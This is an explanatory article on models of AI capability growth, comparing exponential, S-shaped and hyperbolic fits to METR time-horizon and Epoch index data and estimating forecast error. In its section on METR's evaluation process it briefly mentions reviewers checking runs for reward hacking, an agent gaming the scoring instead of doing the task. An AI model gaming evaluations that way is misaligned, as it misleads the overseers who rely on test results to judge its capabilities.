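# Smooth trends or chaotic recursions: models of AI capability growth and how far ahead they can forecast

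## Two ways to describe a growing capability

A model of AI capability growth describes mathematically how the abilities of AI systems change over time. Forecasters use such models to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, and much of the dispute about the speed of AI progress is about which model to use. Every model needs a capability measure $A$, which can be any number that expresses how capable an AI system is. It also needs either a formula that gives $A$ directly from the date or a rule that computes the next value of $A$ from the present one.

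### What the numbers count

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. An AI system's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting part of a trading simulator so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours.

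The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of these tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. For each agent the team fitted a curve of the form

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log \ell)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

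where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $\ell$, $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $\ell$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With a ratio of five, a model whose 50% horizon is one hour would succeed on 80% of its attempts at 12-minute tasks and on 20% of its attempts at five-hour tasks, so the horizon marks one point on a fairly gentle slope.

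METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. An agent running GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are closer to those of a freelancer or a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

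*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series in round figures: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR little basis for an upper bound. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated plot includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse on work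 that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

That unevenness limits what a horizon can represent. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon measures performance on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks an AI can handle. METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

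The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a different route. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long stretches of time, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The index gets round this by using models that took several benchmarks to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of component benchmarks at 41. The formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers:

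$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

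The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR ties capability to an outside unit that anyone can understand, while Epoch gives up that unit so that it can pool many benchmarks.

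The two measures also give progress different shapes. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio held exactly, a horizon that doubled at regular intervals would appear on the ECI as a straight line. The same models over the same years would then show exponential growth on one chart and steady linear growth on the other. A third measure complicates matters further. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers compare models by log-perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts text held back from its training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on it. Over that stretch the time horizon went from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. (Log-perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, which explains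 a good part of the gap.)

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that AI capability has no good vertical axis, because no existing measure guarantees that each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. So a claim that "AI is growing exponentially" is incomplete unless it names the measure. The measures can still be used for forecasting, since one can ask where a particular number will be in two years.

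### Curves that give capability from the date

A closed-form trend is a smooth formula that gives capability directly as a function of the date. Neither METR nor Epoch uses release dates to estimate how capable a model is. Plotting the estimates against time and fitting a curve is a later step, so the shape of the trend comes from the data and isn't built into the measure.

The most common choice is the exponential,

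$$A(t) = A_0 e^{kt}$$

with $A_0$ the value at the start and $k$ the growth rate. It multiplies $A$ by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / k$. Its implication for the future is more growth at the same percentage rate, with no ceiling and no date at which anything special happens. Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons.

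The estimate of $k$ is more secure than that of $A_0$. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes $A_0$ but not $k$.

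An S-curve, or logistic curve, adds a ceiling $L$:

$$A(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)}}$$

At the date $t_m$, the measure $A$ is half its ceiling $L$. Long before $t_m$, the curve is nearly exponential. After $t_m$, growth slows and $A$ levels off just below $L$.

For the hyperbola,

$$A(t) = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and $A$ reaches infinity at the finite date $t^*$. The name for this is singular growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use hyperbolas expect them to fit well for a while and to fail somewhere before $t^*$, as an exponential fails when it runs into a limit.

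A small invented example shows how alike the three can look at first. Suppose a measure stands at 1 in year 0 and at 2 in year 5. All three curves can pass through both points:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 4 | Hyperbola with $t^*$ at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.83 | 2.54 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | infinite |

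Halfway between the two known points, the curves differ by about 10%, far less than the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. Five years later, one curve is near its ceiling and another is beyond the chart's range.

The shape of a curve also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so its straight line is an exponential in hours. Its exponential is a double exponential in hours, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially.

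### Rules that give the next value from the present one

An iterated map, also called a difference equation, is a rule that computes the next value from the present one and that one applies again and again:

$$A_{n+1} = f(A_n)$$

A recursion starts from an initial value and applies the function $f$ to each value to get the next. It doesn't use the date as an input. If $f$ multiplies the value by 1.5 each year and the initial value is 1, the values are 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on.

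The continuous counterpart is a differential equation, $dA/dt = f(A)$, which gives the speed of growth at each level of capability instead of the size of the next jump. The three curves above all solve equations of this kind:

- exponential: $dA/dt = kA$, so that the speed of growth is proportional to the level
- S-curve: $dA/dt = kA(1 - A/L)$, the same rule with a brake that tightens as $A$ nears $L$
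- hyperbola: $dA/dt = A^2/C$, so that doubling the level quadruples the speed

Ord treats the exponential and the hyperbola as cases of one growth law, $dA/dt = kA^q$. The returns exponent $q$ (he writes $r$) is 1 for the exponential and 2 for this hyperbola. For any $q$ above 1, $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date.

A map and the corresponding differential equation give similar results for gentle growth, but they can also differ greatly. The hyperbola in the table obeys $dA/dt = A^2/10$. Suppose instead that each year adds $A^2/10$ to the value at the start of that year. After five years the total is 1.80, where the continuous curve gives 2. After ten years the total is about 6.1, while the curve is infinite. Ord shows that growth in steps of fixed length is never singular, however fast the improvements get bigger. Steps can also carry a quantity past a ceiling that the continuous S-curve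 only approaches. Some very simple maps that do this are chaotic, meaning that they produce bounded, non-repeating behaviour in which small differences at the start grow exponentially on average.

Whether a model of AI growth should use discrete steps or continuous time depends partly on how AI is developed. Developers train and release models one after another, and if each system helps to build its successor, the process has natural steps. But much other development work goes on continuously between releases. Most of the recent literature that Ord surveys uses differential equations, which treat growth as continuous.

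### The path and the mechanism

The rule "multiply by 1.5 each year" and the curve $A_0 \times 1.5^t$ give the same number in every year. So does the differential equation $dA/dt = kA$ if $k$ is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. Nobody could tell from past values, however many or precise, which of the three produced them. The real contrast is therefore between fitting the path that capability has taken and modelling the mechanism that produces the path, rather than between two sorts of formula.

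The two descriptions give different forecasts once something disturbs the process. If capability follows the 1.5 rule for three years, it reaches 3.375. Suppose all developers then stop work for a year. Read literally, the curve still gives 7.59 for year 5, since the date is its only input. The rule, restarted from 3.375 after the pause, gives 5.06, and every later milestone arrives a year late. A sensible forecaster would shift the curve, but only because of a belief about the mechanism. Such a disruption is plausible, since Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

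The same article also reports a deviation in the opposite direction. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Someone who only fits paths can record this as a bend and extend the steeper line. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. This is a claim about mechanism, and if it is right, the slope may keep changing as the systems improve. The scores alone could not have shown what caused the acceleration. METR also examined whether training compute, the computing power used to make a model, had begun to grow faster, and ruled this out as the cause.

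A mechanism is worth having only if its terms correspond to something real, such as research labour or compute. A function $f$ chosen only because it reproduces the past is no better founded than a fitted curve, even if it is called a mechanism, and it usually has more constants to get wrong. A fitted curve needs only a list of scores and dates, but it doesn't show when the conditions behind the trend will cease to hold.

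Which describes AI progress better, a smooth trend over time or a rule that calculates each level of capability from the previous one? And how far ahead can anyone forecast with each? A trend forecast can fail because the forecaster chose the wrong curve, while long forecasts from a chaotic rule would fail even if the forecaster had the rule exactly right.

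## Exponential trends and their forecasting error

An exponential forecast extrapolates from the current level at a growth rate estimated from past data. Its error depends on how accurately the data determine the level and the rate, and on how much growth varies from year to year. Either can make the forecast wrong by a large factor, even if an exponential is the right curve.

### From test results to a growth rate

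METR works out its growth rate in two stages. The first is the logistic curve of success against task length, which METR fits to each AI model separately by choosing the horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$ that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\big(S_i \log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\big)$$

where $S_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeeded, $p_i$ is the probability the curve gives for that task, and $w_i$ is a weight. METR sets the weight at one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, because twenty variants of one puzzle tell it less than twenty unrelated tasks. The slope then gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which is a fifth of the 50% horizon when $\beta$ is about 0.86. For confidence intervals, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and repeats the fit each time.

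The second stage is a straight line through the log horizons against release date:

$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d$$

If the date $d$ is in years, $b$ is the number of doublings per year and $1/b$ is the doubling time. METR fits the line to models that set a record when they were released. Because the line is fitted to logarithms, an error of a factor of two counts the same at one minute as at ten hours.

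METR doesn't evaluate every release, so its record has gaps. In mid-2026, its tracker still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking (an agent gaming the scoring instead of doing the task).

### How the window changes the rate

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling times below are in days, with confidence intervals where METR gave them.

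| Models released from | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Doublings a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 4.1 |

(The new figure for 2019 comes from a hybrid series, because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

These rates all describe the same record but give very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating from there to the end of 2026 gives a horizon of about 20 hours at the rate since 2019, about 40 at the rate since 2023, and about 115 at the rate since 2024. News reports add to the confusion by quoting a rate without the period it covers. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, which is roughly the rate since 2023, but the original headline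 figure was seven months.

A long window includes more models but averages over changes in how developers build AI. A short window picks up those changes sooner but relies on a handful of models, each with a wide uncertainty interval. The choice matters because there is good evidence that growth has not been steady. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

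The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. The measures that did accelerate draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

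The way the time horizon is measured may also account for part of its steep growth since 2024. During that year the leading models' horizon rose from about 6 minutes (GPT-4o) to 40 minutes (o1), mostly within the range that Nguyen and Fithian found easy for AI to cross, so some of those doublings probably took little improvement in capability. The two statisticians don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

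The choice of tasks changes the rate as well. METR's new set has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before, which implies roughly 8 points a year in the earlier period. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam uses a ratio of five ECI points to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that ratio, the index has been rising at 2.8 to 3 horizon doublings a year, which agrees with METR's rate since 2023 but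 is well below its rate since 2024. The ratio comes from models in METR's sample, so the agreement is little more than a consistency check.

Two publications from November 2026 offer evidence on whether the rate has changed again. One of them, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check METR's interpretation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam also points out that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which can steepen one company's trend without steepening the frontier's.

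The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's account of the update, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress can stay on trend in one group of tasks and be slower in another, so any growth rate needs to be stated with the tasks and time window it covers.

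### What the measurement adds to the error

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every model's success curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the set, so its curve falls to 50% only near or beyond the longest tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

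METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was the most sensitive. When METR altered the model's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was better.

If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, that failure lowers the log-likelihood about ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. A few failures on very easy tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Alternative curves that penalize these failures less lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons.

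A handful of tasks can also shift the estimate. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have times measured on people. In noisy data the most extreme values are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. When METR tried to correct for this, the best models' horizons fell by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from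 zero to 60%.

Other corrections work in the opposite direction. METR's task lengths leave out the people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler found that counting those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that could alter the growth rate as well as the level. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

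Because growth is exponential, many of these errors are smaller than they look when converted into calendar time. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut in the horizon is a third of a doubling, or between five and six weeks of progress. The horizon has doubled about eight times since the start of 2024, so taking a third of a doubling off the end lengthens the doubling time by only about 4%.

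Forecasters most need to know the current level, but METR's estimates are least certain for the newest models. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. In June 2026 METR gave three values instead of one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it didn't consider them robust.

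### Error bars from a random walk

A confidence interval on today's horizon leaves open how far growth will stray from its average next year. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond dealt with the same problem for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). Many technologies get cheaper roughly exponentially, as computer chips have done, and the two researchers modelled the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

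$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

In a random walk with drift, $y$ changes each year by a constant $\mu$, called the drift, plus a random shock $\varepsilon_t$ with mean zero and standard deviation $K$. The shocks are permanent because each year's change is added to the previous year's value, so the best forecast starts from the latest value. A forecaster using a regression line would instead expect a technology that is ahead of the line to fall back towards it.

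Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes and then looks $\tau$ years ahead. Two things can go wrong. The shocks of the coming $\tau$ years add up, which contributes a variance of $\tau K^2$. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of $K^2/m$, and every year of the forecast repeats the same mistake, so its contribution grows with the square of $\tau$. Together they give Farmer and Lafond's formula:

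$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

For short forecasts the first term dominates, and the typical error grows with the square root of $\tau$. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. Beyond that, the unknown drift contributes more than future shocks, and the error grows almost in proportion to $\tau$. Because $K$ is also estimated from the same few changes, Farmer and Lafond used Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution.

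They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy technologies, and focused on 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. Using only five consecutive yearly changes at a time, they forecast the same technology's cost for up to 20 years afterwards and compared each forecast with what had happened. They divided each error by that technology's volatility so that they could pool the errors from several thousand forecasts and check them against the formula.

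The errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts reached, as the formula implies, but they were larger than independent shocks would produce because good years tended to follow good years. The formula fit closely once Farmer and Lafond let about 0.6 of each shock carry over into the next year's change. This carryover widens a long forecast's error bars by roughly 30% when the drift is estimated from five yearly changes. The test is persuasive because it scores forecasts on unseen data across many unrelated technologies. No comparable collection of completed histories exists for AI capability.

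The method still carries over easily. The round figures for the time horizon give four steps from GPT-3.5, which Epoch dates to March 2022, to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

| Step | Years | Doublings | Doublings at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

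The horizon grew from 30 seconds to 12 hours in 3.9 years. That is 10.5 doublings, so the drift is about 2.7 doublings a year. Because the steps differ in length, the variance of each shock must grow with the step's duration, and 3.9 years replaces $m$ in the formula. The gaps between the last two columns then give $K$ as about 0.87 doublings for one year.

For one year ahead, the central forecast is $12 \times 2^{2.7}$, or about 77 hours. The standard error is $0.87\sqrt{1 + 1/3.9}$, or 0.97 doublings. With only four steps, the 80% range from the t-distribution is 1.6 doublings either way, or 25 to 230 hours. For two years ahead, the central forecast is about 490 hours, with a range of 90 to 2,700. In calendar time, the ranges are about seven months either way for the first forecast and eleven for the second, which is tolerable for many purposes.

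Four steps are too few to make the exact figures reliable. The horizons also contain measurement error, which behaves differently from a real shock. If a model's score is too high by luck, the next change will tend to look too small, so apparent jumps partly reverse. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite pattern in costs. A careful version for AI would separate measurement error from real shocks and wouldn't start the forecast exactly from the last reading, which is the least certain.

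The formula also treats the drift as constant, which is a bigger weakness. With two years of data, the standard error of the estimated drift is about $0.87/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.6 doublings a year. METR's rate since 2024 is 2.2 doublings a year higher than its rate since 2019, a difference more than three times the standard error. Ordinary shocks don't easily explain a difference that large. Together with Epoch's break at the reasoning models, it suggests that the drift itself rose around 2024. The error bars don't allow for another such change.

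### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a forecast for the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. She reasoned that the long-run rate, a little under two doublings a year, would raise it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

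Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. The horizon had grown from 5 to 12 hours, or about 1.3 doublings, in two and a half months. The rate since 2019 would have produced 0.4 doublings in that time, and the rate since 2024 about 0.85. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She also drew on results from METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 had solved at least some of the time.

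The width of her error bars was reasonable. The range from 15 to 40 hours spans 1.4 doublings, compared with about 1.9 for the same percentiles in the random-walk example. But she had set the drift too close to the long-run average, when recent models were improving faster. Her new figure is close to what the rate since 2024 would give.

The revision may have gone too far. Naam reports that in November Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimated that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, it is above Cotra's original median but within her original range, and far below 100 hours. Todd converted Anthropic's index scores into task lengths rather than using trials on tasks that long, so his estimate is subject to the uncertainty of that conversion.

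Cotra also questioned whether the horizon would still be meaningful at that length. Several people can usefully divide up a month-long software project, but not a one-hour debugging job. If most very long tasks are bundles of shorter ones, agents that reliably handle 80 hours of work might organise themselves to finish projects of almost any size. The horizon, measured in hours of one person's work, would then rise sharply without a matching rise in the difficulty of the tasks they can do. One of her colleagues suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead.

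Naam documents the opposite error, which is to expect too much by treating the horizon as a forecast of real work. Using figures from inside the companies, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons derived from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some gap is expected because an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a 20-month delay if real-task horizons also doubled every four months. Naam estimates that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026.

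## Exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic fits to the same record

The random-walk error bars assume that growth stays exponential on average. If growth instead follows an S-curve or a hyperbola, they don't cover the resulting forecast error. There is a reasonable case for each curve. METR's time horizons have stayed fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart since 2019, which favours the exponential. Nothing grows without limit, so some S-curve has to be right eventually. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, growth could be faster than exponential for a while, which is the usual argument for a hyperbola. People have fitted all three curves to METR's data and drawn opposite conclusions.

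### An inflection in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues for an S-curve. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted one to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They chose the curve's ceiling, growth rate and midpoint to minimise the mean squared error. The midpoint is the inflection, the date at which the gain per month stops rising and starts to fall. Their fit put it at 6 June 2025, so the fastest growth was already over. METR had also tried an S-curve but placed the inflection far in the future.

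The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. This measure gives the S-curve an advantage, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize it, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

If a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at two minutes instead of four, and GPT-5's at 110 minutes instead of 137, the errors are 2 and 27 minutes. Once squared, the GPT-5 error counts about 180 times as much as the GPT-4 error. Measured in doublings, the errors are 1 and 0.3, and the GPT-4 error counts about ten times as much after squaring. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Their horizons had been growing by roughly similar numbers of minutes, so an S-curve fits them well because it is nearly straight around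 its midpoint.

The S-curve fits older models much worse than newer ones. A curve that has its inflection on 6 June 2025 and passes through o1's 40 minutes and GPT-5's 137 minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 18 seconds and GPT-3.5 about one second. METR measured 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 30 seconds for GPT-3.5. The curve's values are too low by factors of 13 and 30, yet the two errors together add less than 2 to the mean squared error.

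The right scale depends on how the size of the measurement errors varies. Squared error in minutes suits data in which every reading is uncertain by the same number of minutes. METR's readings are more uncertain for longer horizons. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, while a 30-second horizon is not uncertain by hours. Logarithms are the right scale when errors are proportional to the reading. But a line fitted to the logarithms of six years of data hardly moves when the last few points depart from the trend, so it can miss a recent slowdown.

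Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of squared errors unfair because they and METR optimised different things. They scored every curve on the data they had fitted it to, their models have more constants than METR's, and they write that the data alone can't rule out either growth or a plateau. They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, without offering a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still denies that the data support exponential growth even over short periods, which is too strong a claim given those caveats.

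### The ceiling the curve implies

Unlike an exponential, an S-curve predicts a ceiling, at twice its height at the inflection. The curve through o1 and GPT-5 has a ceiling of about 220 minutes, or 3.7 hours. The published error also limits how high the ceiling could be. A mean squared error of 27.4 over 15 models gives a total squared error of about 411, so the fitted curve can't miss any single model by more than about 20 minutes. The curve was therefore no higher than 157 minutes at GPT-5's release and lower still at the inflection two months earlier, so its ceiling must be below 5.3 hours.

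Later models were measured on METR's larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the fit's ceiling by the same percentage gives a central estimate of 5.7 hours and an upper limit of just over 8. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the newest of the 15 models, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, though the lower end of its interval is still under the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview clearly exceeded the ceiling that spring, since even the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is above the upper limit.

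This counts against one particular S-curve. A much higher one could still be right, and there is a mathematical reason why early data can't exclude it. Long before the inflection, an S-curve is approximately

$$A(t) \approx L e^{-k t_m}\, e^{kt}$$

so the data fix only $k$ and the product $L e^{-k t_m}$. Doubling the ceiling $L$ and moving the midpoint $t_m$ later by one doubling time leaves the early curve unchanged. With a doubling time of four months, a ceiling ten times as high delays the inflection by only 13 months. Someone who is confident that AI capability has a limit, but unsure of its size by a factor of ten, should be unsure of the date of the slowdown by about a year.

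### Base models multiplied by reasoning

The second model in the same paper has more to do with how developers build AI. Ge and colleagues split capability into the strength of the base model and the gain from training it to reason, and multiplied the two:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are functions of the release date $d$, and $r$ is zero for models that don't reason. If both are S-curves, one can level off while the other keeps the total growing fast.

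The paper proves a general result for a product of $k$ S-curves whose inflections are evenly spaced. Each component grows at a constant percentage rate before its inflection and hardly at all afterwards. The product therefore starts out growing $k$ times as fast as a single component, loses roughly one component's worth of growth at each inflection, and levels off after the last. On this view, an exponential that lasts for years means that new technologies have kept arriving as the gains from old ones ran out, and this isn't guaranteed to continue. The paper leaves it to people who know the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

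The fit to METR's data puts the inflection of base capability on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026, which was still in the future when the paper appeared. The forecast agrees with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, which makes it harder to test than the single S-curve. At METR's seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes would have grown to about six hours by June 2026. If base capability had levelled off by then, the ceiling is at most twice that, or about 12 hours on the old tasks and 19 on the new ones. Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours is compatible with this ceiling. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours in November is above the ceiling, but he converted that estimate from index scores.

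The goodness-of-fit figures for this model don't help much, because they partly reflect how Ge and colleagues fitted each curve, not just its shape. The mean squared error was 204 with S-curves for $b$ and $r$, 512 with flexible splines, and 2,875 with exponentials. The last figure is more than eight times that of METR's plain exponential, even though the two-part version could nearly reproduce METR's curve by making the reasoning term negligible. The gap arose because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success and failure on individual tasks and only afterwards compared the resulting horizons with METR's.

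Another version of the idea adds S-curves instead of multiplying them. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled the history of AI as a sum of several logistic waves, one for each generation of technology. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between about 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental innovation. However, they fitted the waves to cumulative counts of well-known AI systems and research papers, with data ending in 2023. These counts measure how active the field is, and researchers could publish fewer notable systems each year while each one improved on the last by more.

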